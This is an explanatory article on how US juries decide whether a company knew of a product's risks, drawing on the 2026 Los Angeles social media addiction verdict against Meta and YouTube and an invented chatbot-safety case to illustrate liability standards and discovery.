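# How Juries Judge Technical Evidence of What a Company Knew About Risks

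## What a jury is asked to decide, and how its work is studied

When a person in the United States sues a company over harm from its product, the case often depends on whether the company knew, or should have known, about the danger beforehand. If the case goes to trial, a jury of local residents usually decides that question, and few of them have any training in the science or engineering at issue. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury considered it for Meta, which owns Instagram, and for YouTube, which belongs to Google. A 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as K.G.M., said that the two platforms had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes when asked whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors. They gave the same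 answer about YouTube. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million for her losses and, as CBS News reported, another $3 million to punish the companies.

### From complaint to appeal

A civil case begins when the person who claims harm, the plaintiff, files a complaint that describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy, usually money. In federal court the defendant generally has 21 days to answer, according to the guide to civil cases by U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public information service. The defendant can also ask the judge to dismiss the case at once, for example because the law offers no remedy for what the complaint describes.

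A case that survives this moves into discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers also question witnesses and experts under oath, in what are called depositions. Discovery is usually the plaintiff's only way to see the test results or internal email that may show what the company knew. Jurors see only the material that one side chooses to offer at trial and the judge allows.

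After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling that ends all or part of the case without a trial. The judge grants it when the parties have no real dispute about the facts and the law clearly favors one of them. A jury therefore decides what the company knew only when the evidence leaves that open to dispute.

At trial, the plaintiff's lawyer speaks first and calls the first witnesses. After those witnesses testify, the defendant can ask for a directed verdict, arguing that the plaintiff has failed to prove an essential part of the claim. If the judge refuses, the defense presents its own witnesses, and both sides make closing arguments. The judge also instructs the jurors on the law they must apply. In California, jurors take a copy of these instructions into the jury room, where they choose a presiding juror, discuss the evidence and fill in the verdict form.

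The verdict form divides the claim into a series of questions. After the question about Meta's knowledge, jurors had to decide whether Meta knew, or should have known, that users would not realize the danger, whether it failed to warn adequately, whether a reasonable platform operator would have warned, and whether the missing warning was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. A "no" to any question would have ended that claim. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days.

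The losing side can then ask the trial judge for a new trial, or for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, in which the judge sets aside the jury's verdict and rules for the losing side. Meta and YouTube filed motions of this kind (MyNewsLA.com, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied their requests for a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Appeal judges look mainly for legal mistakes. In federal court, the Seventh Amendment to the Constitution, which guarantees civil juries, also limits how far judges may re-examine facts a jury has decided.

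### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The judge rules on the law and on which evidence the jurors may hear. The jurors decide what happened, whether the defendant is responsible and how much it must pay, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. Some of their questions are purely factual, such as whether an engineer read a particular report. They also decide whether a company should have known of a danger, which depends partly on how careful they think a company ought to be. Jurors get little help with that judgment because jury instructions leave the components of "reasonableness" undefined, as Diamond and Salerno point out in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, a review of research on juries in injury suits.

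Legal rules also limit what jurors may consider. In Los Angeles, the judge instructed jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. saw, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Courts keep information about insurance from jurors and don't tell them about lawyers' fees, although both affect how much money a plaintiff ends up with. Diamond and Salerno note that jurors see both as relevant to fair compensation but get no guidance on handling them.

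### Burdens of proof and divided juries

On most questions in a civil case, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins on that question. New Mexico's standard instruction, NMOneSource's *Burden of proof; greater weight of the evidence; clear and convincing evidence*, includes the sentence "Evenly balanced evidence is not sufficient."

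Some questions must be proved by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden. California judges tell jurors this means proof that a fact is "highly probable", the wording in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2025). The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal judges in the western states, ranks this standard above a preponderance of the evidence and below the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Los Angeles jurors applied it when they decided whether each company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, the finding that made punitive damages possible.

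The burden of proof can change a jury's answer, as an invented case shows. Suppose a company's tests of its chatbot find 3 harmful replies in 10,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. The product handles 2 million such conversations a month, so the company should expect about 600 harmful replies a month. A user comes to harm and sues. The head of the product testifies that she never saw the test results, but her calendar lists a meeting about them. Under the ordinary burden, jurors who think it somewhat more likely than not that she knew must find that she did. If the plaintiff had to prove the same fact by clear and convincing evidence, those jurors would have to find that the plaintiff had failed to prove it.

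The number of jurors who must agree also varies. Federal civil juries have between six and 12 members and must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, while California requires nine of 12. The argument for the looser rule is largely practical, since it prevents one or two holdouts from deadlocking the jury. After a deadlock, the parties must try the case again before new jurors, "at additional cost to everyone", according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5013. Deadlocked Jury Admonition* (2025). The objection is that once nine jurors agree, they have less reason to answer those who disagree. Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, reported that two jurors in the Los Angeles case consistently disagreed with the other ten on liability. Under a unanimity rule, those two votes would have blocked the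 verdict.

Under California's rule, the nine jurors who agree on one answer need not be the same nine who agree on the next, as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5017. Polling the Jury* (2025) states. Each question can have three dissenters, so over four questions each of the 12 jurors could dissent once. A plaintiff could therefore, in principle, win on every question even though no juror accepted the whole claim.

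### How few claims reach a jury

Most civil cases end before trial, either by a judge's ruling or by settlement. In the year to September 30, 2025, federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases, of which 1,182, or about three in a thousand, went to a jury trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. Juries heard 109 of the 162,125 personal injury suits between citizens of different states (leaving out road accidents, medical claims and a few others). This category probably includes many linked claims against the same manufacturers, which tend to be closed in large groups, so a stand-alone suit may be more likely to reach a jury. Jury trials were more common in 1990, when federal juries heard 4,783 civil cases, although the courts closed only about half as many cases as in 2025.

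Jury trials are also rare in state courts. In *How Low Can They Go?*, the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, compiled National Center for State Courts records for 2024. Among the states that reported, California had the highest share of civil cases resolved by juries, at 0.28%. About half of incoming civil cases are contract matters such as debt collection, so the rate for tort cases, meaning claims for wrongful injury, is a better guide here. That rate ranged from zero to 2.3%.

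Verdicts matter beyond the cases that produce them because lawyers use them to estimate what a claim is worth. Open Casebook's *Introduction* to civil procedure borrows the law professor Bob Mnookin's phrase for this, that people settle "in the Shadow of Law". Suppose both sides think a plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning $6 million. Leaving legal costs aside, the claim is worth about $1.8 million. If a verdict in a similar case persuades them that the chance is 50%, the value rises to $3 million without another trial.

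Courts sometimes hold a trial partly to show both sides how their arguments fare before a jury. K.G.M.'s case was such a trial, called a bellwether, from a group of thousands of similar suits. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial began. MLex, a legal news service, reported that eight more such trials lay ahead in Los Angeles. Jury selection for another trial there, against Meta and Snap, began on October 28, 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026).

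The verdicts people hear about are skewed toward large awards. Diamond and Salerno describe a comparison with official court data that found this skew in the commercial verdict reports that lawyers and researchers use. News coverage is skewed the same way. Greene reports in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* that plaintiffs won about half of civil trials in the 75 most populous US counties in 2001, and that the median award to a winner was $27,000.

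Outside the United States, a judge would almost always decide what a manufacturer knew. Greene, writing in about 2009 with figures from around 2000, found that civil juries had nearly disappeared elsewhere. In England, fewer than 1% of civil trials had a jury, and parties had the right to ask for one in only four kinds of claim, such as defamation and fraud. Canadian courts used juries mainly in tort cases, and a judge would probably grant a request to drop the jury if the facts looked too complex for laypeople.

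### How researchers study juries

Jurors deliberate in private and give no reasons for their verdict, so researchers have to study their decisions indirectly, by asking the judge, simulating a trial, recording a real jury or interviewing jurors afterwards.

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel made the first of these approaches famous with *The American Jury* (1966). They asked judges presiding over jury trials to write down the verdict they would have given. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reports that judge and jury agreed in 78% of civil trials. Plaintiffs win about half of civil trials, so judge and jury would agree about half the time by chance. The disagreements in the other 22% favored neither plaintiffs nor defendants by much.

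The main advantage of this method is that judge and jury decide the same case. Comparisons of jury trials with judge-only trials lack this advantage, because the parties choose who will decide and may send different kinds of cases to each. However, Kalven and Zeisel did not check whether the judges had answered before they heard the verdict, though some later researchers did. Agreement between judge and jury also cannot show that a verdict was right. Hans stresses that many cases have no single correct verdict, and judges may know no more science than jurors do. She cites research that only 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology. Agreement on who should win is also weak evidence that judge and jury agree on narrower questions, such as how to read a company's test report.

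Experiments with mock jurors, who decide an invented or simplified case as a juror would, are by far the most common way to study juries. Researchers randomly assign participants to versions of a trial that differ in one respect, so any difference in verdicts must come from that difference or from chance. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos (1994), for instance, gave judges and jurors one of three versions of a product liability case. Some heard a potentially biasing piece of evidence, some learned of it but were also told it was inadmissible, and the rest never learned of it. Both judges and jurors who knew of the evidence found the defendant liable more often, even when they were supposed to ignore it.

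Researchers cannot draw causal conclusions from court records alone, as they can from jury simulations, but simulations are often unrealistic. Many experimenters use a short written summary, leave out cross-examination or recruit students, and no real money is at stake. The best simulations use videotaped trials, people who have come to court for jury service, and group deliberation. Diamond and Salerno cite evidence that simple and elaborate simulations often produce similar verdicts, which is somewhat reassuring, but how closely either kind matches real juries remains unknown.

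Researchers could instead record real juries, but US law mostly forbids it. Researchers on Kalven and Zeisel's project taped a few deliberations, and playing one of the tapes at a judicial conference caused an uproar. Congress and most state legislatures then banned the practice. The main exception is the Arizona Jury Project, in which researchers videotaped 50 civil trials and their deliberations with permission from a Pima County court, the jurors, the lawyers and the parties. These recordings show what jurors say to one another, including how they test one witness's story against another's. But 50 trials from a single county are unlikely to include many long disputes over a large company's research files, and jurors who know they are being recorded may behave differently.

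Most of what researchers know about jury deliberations in large product cases comes from case studies, in which they follow one trial closely and interview its jurors afterwards. Case studies can show details that matter in a dispute over corporate knowledge, such as which memo jurors remembered and how they interpreted it. They can also show whether confusion about the science led to a bad verdict. In one trade secrets trial, the legal scholar Richard Lempert concluded that complex chemistry had mystified the jurors, yet thought that all but one favored a sensible verdict.

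Interviews depend on memory, and jurors may describe a view they formed during deliberation as their first impression. Diamond and Salerno put more trust in interviews held soon after the trial and in accounts that most of the jury share. They are warier of jurors' explanations of what swayed them. A juror may reliably report that the group talked about insurance, but is less likely to admit, or even know, that the talk changed the award.

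## Which legal standard applies: what counts as knowing of a risk

The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, of a danger to minors. Some other claims don't depend on what the company knew, while others require the plaintiff to show that someone with real authority understood the danger and went ahead anyway. Plaintiffs often bring several claims at once, so the same test report can be decisive for part of a case and irrelevant to the rest.

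Most of this law comes from state courts and differs between states. Courts often borrow from the Restatements, summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement has legal force only where a court adopts it. The product liability volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate instructions or warnings. The invented chatbot company, whose tests found 3 harmful replies in 10,000 simulated crisis conversations, could face a claim of each kind if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, which is contested.

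### Manufacturing defects

A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from what its maker intended, such as a truck that leaves the factory with a badly fitted bolt. Section 2 of the Restatement, which appears in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, covers any product that "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". This is strict liability, so the company pays even if it was careful. California's model instruction, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that the defect existed when the product left the defendant's possession, and that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant knew of the defect.

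Plaintiffs still have to identify the flaw. Tiburicio Ledesma said he crashed because the rear axle of his Ford pickup came loose, while Ford argued that the crash had knocked it loose. Jurors sided with him and awarded $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2007 because the judge had not told jurors that a manufacturing defect must be a deviation from Ford's specifications. Without that instruction, they could have treated a design flaw as a manufacturing defect, even though design claims in Texas require proof of a safer alternative.

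The chatbot company's test results would hardly matter to a manufacturing claim. If engineers accidentally released a version without its crisis filter, a user harmed by that version could have such a claim even if nobody at the company noticed the mistake. If the version the company meant to release gave three harmful replies in 10,000, that would look more like a design problem. A plaintiff might argue that the company's written rules forbid such replies, so each one departs from the intended design. The company would answer that the model ran exactly as built, and cases about trucks and bolts don't settle that dispute.

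### Design defects

A design defect affects every unit, so comparing the product with its blueprint doesn't reveal the defect. California plaintiffs can use either of two tests, which the California Supreme Court summarized in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991).

Under the consumer-expectation test, jurors decide whether the product failed to "perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected" (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, 2025). What the company knew probably doesn't matter under this test. Justice Allen Broussard, concurring in *Anderson*, cited an earlier case in which a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from ordinary use of a tampon relied only on consumer expectations. The appeal court approved the trial judge's refusal to tell jurors that the maker had no duty to warn of unknowable dangers. But Broussard wrote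 only for himself, and the majority left the question open.

The risk–benefit test, also called risk–utility, requires jurors to weigh a design's benefits against its dangers. New Jersey courts have used law professor John Wade's list of factors, which appears in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). The factors include the product's usefulness, the likelihood and seriousness of injury, the availability of a safer substitute, and whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without making the product much less useful or too expensive. In California, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Restatement version is harder on plaintiffs, who must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm". A company can therefore defend itself by arguing that nobody could have expected this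 kind of injury.

States disagree about which test to use. Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half have eliminated or restricted the consumer-expectation test in favor of risk–utility. Supporters of the consumer-expectation test see it as closest to the plaintiff-friendly aims of product liability, while critics consider it vague and easy for juries to misuse. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt the Restatement (Third) on products.

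In the chatbot case, a jury applying the consumer-expectations test would consider how safely an ordinary user expects a chatbot to respond to someone in crisis. The company's tests would be evidence of how the product performed, not of anyone's state of mind. Under the risk–benefit test, the plaintiff would propose a design change, perhaps a second model that checks each reply. Jurors would need to know how many of the harmful replies the checker would have stopped, what it would have cost and how many helpful conversations it would have cut short. If the company's engineers had tried such a checker and found that it stopped two of the three harmful replies but also blocked one good conversation in ten, both sides could cite that result.

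### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the issue is the company's conduct: whether it took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. The best-known attempt to make this precise comes from Judge Learned Hand, who decided a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss, a defendant who skips the precaution is negligent when

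B < P × L.

In *What Juries Can't Do Well*, Hastie and Viscusi give the example of a railroad that could have repaired a stretch of track for $2.3 million and avoided an accident that cost $24 million. Someone who puts the probability of the accident at 25% would calculate an expected loss of $6 million and conclude that the railroad should have made the repair. If the probability were below about 9.6% ($2.3 million divided by $24 million), the repair would have cost more than the expected loss.

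Standard jury instructions generally describe reasonable care in words, without the Hand formula, but the formula still helps identify which facts matter. P, the probability of harm, should be what a careful company would have estimated beforehand, so a company cannot lower it by choosing not to investigate. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with the part of the expected loss it would prevent.

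Suppose a filter would cost the chatbot company $500,000 a month and stop 80% of the 600 harmful replies expected each month, or 480 of them. Suppose also that a serious injury causes a loss of $1 million. If one harmful reply in 200 leads to such an injury, the filter prevents 2.4 injuries a month, worth $2.4 million, and the company is negligent to leave it out. If only one in 10,000 does, the filter prevents $48,000 of harm a month, and a reasonable company could decide against it. The break-even point is about one injury per 960 harmful replies. The negligence claim therefore depends on how often a harmful reply injures someone, but the company's tests measure only how often the chatbot gives such a reply.

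### Failure to warn

A product that works as its designers intended can still be defective if it lacks a warning about a danger users don't know about. Failure-to-warn claims appeal to plaintiffs because a warning usually costs little and leaves the product as useful as before. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the risk was "known" or "knowable" in light of knowledge "generally accepted in the scientific community" when the defendant made or sold the product. The plaintiff must also prove that the danger was substantial and that ordinary consumers would not have recognized it.

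The older instruction covered risks that were knowable through the "scientific knowledge available" at the time. When the Judicial Council of California considered changing this definition of "knowable" in 2011, the proposal drew more public comment than any other revision in that round. The older wording arguably included a danger that only a minority of scientists had described, but that is harder to argue under the current wording. The committee that drafted the current wording believed it captured the courts' own standard, which requires the knowledge to be generally recognized, prevailing and the best available. For the chatbot company, the word "known" may matter more. If its own researchers had found a danger that outside scientists had not yet described, the company would have trouble arguing that general acceptance was necessary.

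Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence*, a plaintiff who claims negligent failure to warn must also prove that a reasonable manufacturer would have given a warning. The Los Angeles verdict form included a question of this kind. The court in *Anderson* illustrated the difference between negligence and strict liability with a manufacturer whose own tests contradicted those of other scientists. That company might reasonably decide not to warn and so avoid liability for negligence. Under strict liability it would still have to warn of a danger known to the scientific community, because users must be able to decide for themselves whether to take the risk. Justice Stanley Mosk thought the difference often had little practical effect, since either way the plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of the danger.

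In California, drug manufacturers do not have to warn of risks that are "merely speculative or conjectural", or so remote as to be negligible. If a court applied the same rule to chatbots, the company would emphasize that 99.97% of its simulated conversations went well, and the plaintiff would emphasize the 600 harmful replies a month.

A vague warning may not be enough either. In *Anderson*, the court worried about companies escaping liability with warnings too broad to be useful. A notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes might seem too broad to jurors, who usually decide whether a warning is adequate.

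The plaintiff must also show that the missing warning contributed to the harm. New Jersey courts make this easier by presuming that a worker who receives an adequate warning will follow it, according to the official summary of the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc* (2020). Causation is harder to show for a chatbot user in crisis, because distress may affect whether the user reads a warning.

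### When ignorance is a defense

Companies that did not know of a danger often rely on the state-of-the-art defense, arguing that the danger could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when they sold the product. Courts have disagreed about whether this should matter in strict liability, partly because they disagree about whether juries can judge if a danger was discoverable.

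The New Jersey Supreme Court gave the strictest answer in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers exposed to asbestos, some from the 1930s onward, had developed lung diseases and cancers. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s doctors had believed the danger was limited to textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. The court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true but still rejected the defense. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, so the law treats the manufacturer as if it had known of the danger, which the judges called a legal fiction.

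The judges gave three reasons for making companies pay for undiscovered dangers. Manufacturers can insure against injuries and include the cost in their prices, which the judges thought fairer than leaving the cost with sick workers. This also gives companies a reason to look for dangers, since what science knows about a product depends partly on how much its industry spends on research. Finally, the court doubted that jurors could understand "scientific knowability", which would require experts to speculate about what someone could have discovered in a given year. It feared that jurors would instead decide whether the company was to blame.

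The main objection to *Beshada* is that nobody can warn of a danger that nobody can discover. The New Jersey Supreme Court largely accepted this two years later in the case of Carol Ann Feldman, whose teeth turned gray after she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a drug manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about. But it required the manufacturer to prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a manufacturer would therefore lose on that question under *Feldman* but win under California's instruction, which requires the plaintiff to prove that the risk was known or knowable.

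*Feldman* also shows how much can depend on dates. Feldman took the drug, or one like it, from 1960 until the end of 1963. Scientific articles had linked drugs of this type to changes in animals' bones and teeth since 1956, and the experts disagreed about when a link to staining in children became clear. But on November 16, 1962, the manufacturer wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, proposing a warning about tooth discoloration on all its drugs of this type. It sold Declomycin without the warning for another year. The jury found for the company, but the court ordered a new trial because no reasonable jury could have found that the company lacked knowledge in 1963. The company also argued that it needed the FDA's approval to add a warning, but the court found nothing in the regulations that would have stopped the company from adding one.

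California reached a similar position in *Anderson*, a suit by an electrician who had worked around asbestos at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976. The California Supreme Court held that a company can present state-of-the-art evidence in a failure-to-warn case, because otherwise it would become the "virtual insurer" of everyone who used its product. The court later applied the same requirement of known or knowable risk to prescription drugs. *Beshada* was itself an asbestos case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court was still relying on it in asbestos cases in 2020.

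The chatbot company could hardly use this defense for the kind of failure its own tests had found. It would have a better chance if the harm came about in a way no one had described, for instance if replies became dangerous only after months of daily conversation. Even then, a court might ask whether anyone had tried to test for it.

### The expert standard and the duty to test

Courts judge what a manufacturer should have known by comparing it with an expert in its field, not with an ordinary careful business. Under California's version, which the Judicial Council of California quotes in its notes to judges, a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and is presumed to know their results. The court in *Feldman* reasoned that the manufacturer usually is the expert, often tests the product itself, and chose to sell it for profit. A standard based on what each company actually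 knew would favor companies that employed no experts.

The New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers would be enough to require a warning, even without proof that the drug had caused the problem. The chatbot company's support inbox could therefore matter as much as its research reports. The court added that manufacturers in fields that affect public health may have to seek out information about how people use their products. The duty to warn can also continue after the sale, so a drug company that later learns of a danger may have to notify the doctors it has already supplied.

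Whether a company has a duty to run its own tests is less clear. The *Feldman* opinion quotes a leading treatise saying that a manufacturer "may also be required to make tests". But a separate claim for failure to test is awkward because the plaintiff must prove what the missing test would have found. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a California appeal court refused to recognize an independent duty to do long-term testing, partly for that reason. A plaintiff usually has a stronger case arguing that the danger was knowable and using the lack of testing as evidence that the company didn't take reasonable care.

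A test that is too small can also mislead a company. Suppose the chatbot company had simulated only 1,000 crisis conversations, and the true rate of harmful replies was 3 in 10,000. The test would have about a 74% chance of finding none. If it found none, the company could honestly say that its testing had found no problem. That might help it against a negligence claim if 1,000 conversations was a reasonable number to test. It would not help against a strict liability claim for failure to warn if experts in the field already accepted that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously to people in crisis.

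### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company can know something only through the people who work for it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two ways courts have attributed people's conduct and intentions to corporations. Under respondeat superior, a company is liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. Courts also sometimes treat the intent of senior officers as the company's own. For most civil claims, what an employee learns about matters within her job counts as the company's knowledge. In the chatbot case, the company would therefore have actual knowledge of the failures through the tester who ran the 10,000 simulations, even if the head of the product never opened the report.

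Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report cash transactions above that amount, and the government accused it of willfully failing to do so. The judge told jurors to add up what the employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the conviction, reasoning that a company should not escape responsibility by dividing its knowledge among departments.

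This idea, often called collective knowledge, remains disputed. Facts known to different employees can be added together, but it is not obvious that several innocent people can together have a guilty state of mind. In *Bank of New England*, the judges also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC rejected a collective knowledge jury instruction because it allowed jurors to find that the company had acted knowingly even if no individual employee had.

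The chatbot company could easily be in this position. Its tester knows the failure rate, and an analyst in another department knows how many crisis conversations the chatbot handles, but nobody has multiplied the two. If jurors are allowed to combine what the two employees know, the company knew enough to expect the 600 harmful replies a month. If they aren't, the plaintiff can still argue that the company should have known, since a competent safety team would have done the multiplication. Collective knowledge therefore matters most when the plaintiff has to prove actual knowledge.

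In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge when a defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A product head who suspected that the crisis replies were dangerous and canceled the tests so that no record would exist could meet that standard. One who cut every testing budget by a fifth without thinking about crisis conversations would not, though she might well have been negligent.

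### Conscious disregard

Punitive damages generally require more than knowledge. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025), malice, one of the three grounds the Los Angeles jurors considered, includes despicable conduct with a "willful and knowing disregard" of other people's safety. The defendant must have been "aware of the probable dangerous consequences" of the conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them, so constructive knowledge is not enough.

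For a company to owe punitive damages under section 3294(b) of California's Civil Code, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed the wrongful conduct, authorized it, or known of it and approved it afterwards. A managing agent is an employee whose decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". Courts look at how much discretion the person had rather than at job titles. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court counted a manager responsible for eight shops as a managing agent. The chatbot company's tester would almost certainly not qualify, so the tester's knowledge could be enough for a failure-to-warn claim but not for punitive damages.

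Other states word the standard differently. Florida's instruction, available through Justia, refers to "conscious disregard or indifference", and indifference sounds easier to prove. Hastie and Viscusi used an instruction they regarded as typical, under which a reckless defendant must have been "subjectively conscious" of a grave danger. But a later sentence also covers a defendant who knew facts that would have revealed the danger to any reasonable person. Under that sentence, jurors could punish a company whose managers had the relevant facts but did not understand them.

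Suppose the chatbot company's head of product read a memo with the figure of 600 harmful replies a month and a proposal for a filter. If she rejected the filter because people would spend less time using the chatbot, a plaintiff would have a strong argument for conscious disregard. If she approved it and the user was harmed while engineers were still building it, the argument would be much weaker. If she believed, on reasonable advice, that the replies were tactless rather than dangerous, she arguably was not aware of the danger.

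Both sides would also argue about the word "probable". A harmful reply was very unlikely in any one conversation, but some were almost certain across 2 million conversations. The plaintiff would count all the conversations together, and that is probably the better reading, because the instruction concerns the consequences of the company's conduct, and releasing a product to millions of people is one decision with many consequences. The company could still argue that a harmful reply is not an injury, and that it had no evidence that serious injuries were probable.

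### Where scienter belongs

Scienter means a guilty state of mind, and strictly speaking, the term applies to claims about deception. Lawyers also use it more loosely. Wade, for example, wrote that in strict product liability "the scienter is supplied as a matter of law", meaning only that jurors should assume the company knew of the danger.

In an ordinary fraud claim, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. For securities fraud, the US Supreme Court described scienter in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and federal appeals courts have since accepted some kinds of recklessness too. Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive claim without proving intent. But to win civil penalties for breaking one of its rules, it must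 show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly imply that it knew.

These cases depend on what the company said and what the speaker knew at the time. Suppose the chatbot company advertised its product as safe for people in crisis. A marketing manager who had never heard of the tests might have made that false statement without scienter, even if the company lost a product claim over the same replies. An executive who had read the test report and then told investors that testing had found no harmful replies would face a much greater risk of liability. Investors who lost money could sue even if no user had been harmed.

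## How evidence of knowledge reaches the jury

Suppose the chatbot company's tester wrote a four-page report on the 10,000 simulated crisis conversations. She gave the failure rate, included the three harmful replies, recommended a filter and added that the company was "one bad night away from a headline". Months later a user in crisis came to harm and his family sued. The report may be the best evidence of what the company knew, but jurors will see it only if the company kept it and handed it over, and the judge doesn't exclude it.

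### Keeping the report

Companies don't generally have to keep every test result, but they must start preserving documents once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before one arrives. A letter from the family's lawyer would clearly trigger this duty. The company then has to suspend automatic deletion and tell the relevant staff to keep their files, an instruction known as a litigation hold.

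In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs penalties for losing electronic records. According to Grimm (2015), a judge must first find that the party should have preserved the record, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the record can't be restored or replaced. If a copy of the report survives in a colleague's mailbox, the judge can't impose sanctions under this rule. If no copy survives and the loss hurts the family's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as letting the family's lawyers tell jurors about the missing file. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence before imposing the harshest measures, which include telling jurors to presume that the file was unfavorable to the company or entering judgment against it.

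According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several federal appeals courts had let judges tell jurors to assume that evidence lost through negligence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, before this version of the rule took effect in December 2015. The new rule did not change the law on physical evidence, such as a broken part. Its defenders argue that a careless deletion reveals little about what a file contained, and that fear of sanctions had pushed companies to store almost everything. Critics object that intent is hard to prove when the party that lost the file is the one that knows why. If the chatbot company's engineers simply forgot to switch off a 90-day deletion schedule, jurors would probably not see the report or be told to assume it was unfavorable to the company.

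The duty to preserve evidence applies to plaintiffs too. In August 2026, as 29 states prepared for trial against Meta in Oakland, Meta tried to block testimony from Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, because he had sent self-deleting messages on Signal (Swift (2026), *Meta moves to block 'star' witness Bejar testimony*). The judge refused, calling the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness" (Law360, *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*).

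### Finding it

The family's lawyers don't know that the report exists, so they ask for categories of documents, such as all tests of the chatbot's replies to people in crisis. In federal court they can get any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to the needs of the case. The company's own lawyers then search its files, often using agreed search terms or software that ranks files by likely relevance. A good-faith search could miss a report titled "Q3 tone regression" if the tester never used any of the search terms.

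A company can turn over an enormous number of documents in a lawsuit. In a suit by the District of Columbia against Meta, one document has a serial number above 1.39 million. Such numbers usually count pages, so Meta probably produced well over a million pages.

Discovery can also reveal who opened a file. Before the Oakland trial, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce "collaborator" and "viewer" data for dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. In the chatbot case, a log showing that the head of product's account had the report open for 11 minutes would be stronger evidence against her than the calendar entry.

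### Reports that pass through lawyers

Attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice, but the company must show that each document qualifies. A separate protection, for work product, covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. The other side can still obtain the factual parts of this material if it has a substantial need for them and no other reasonable way to get the information.

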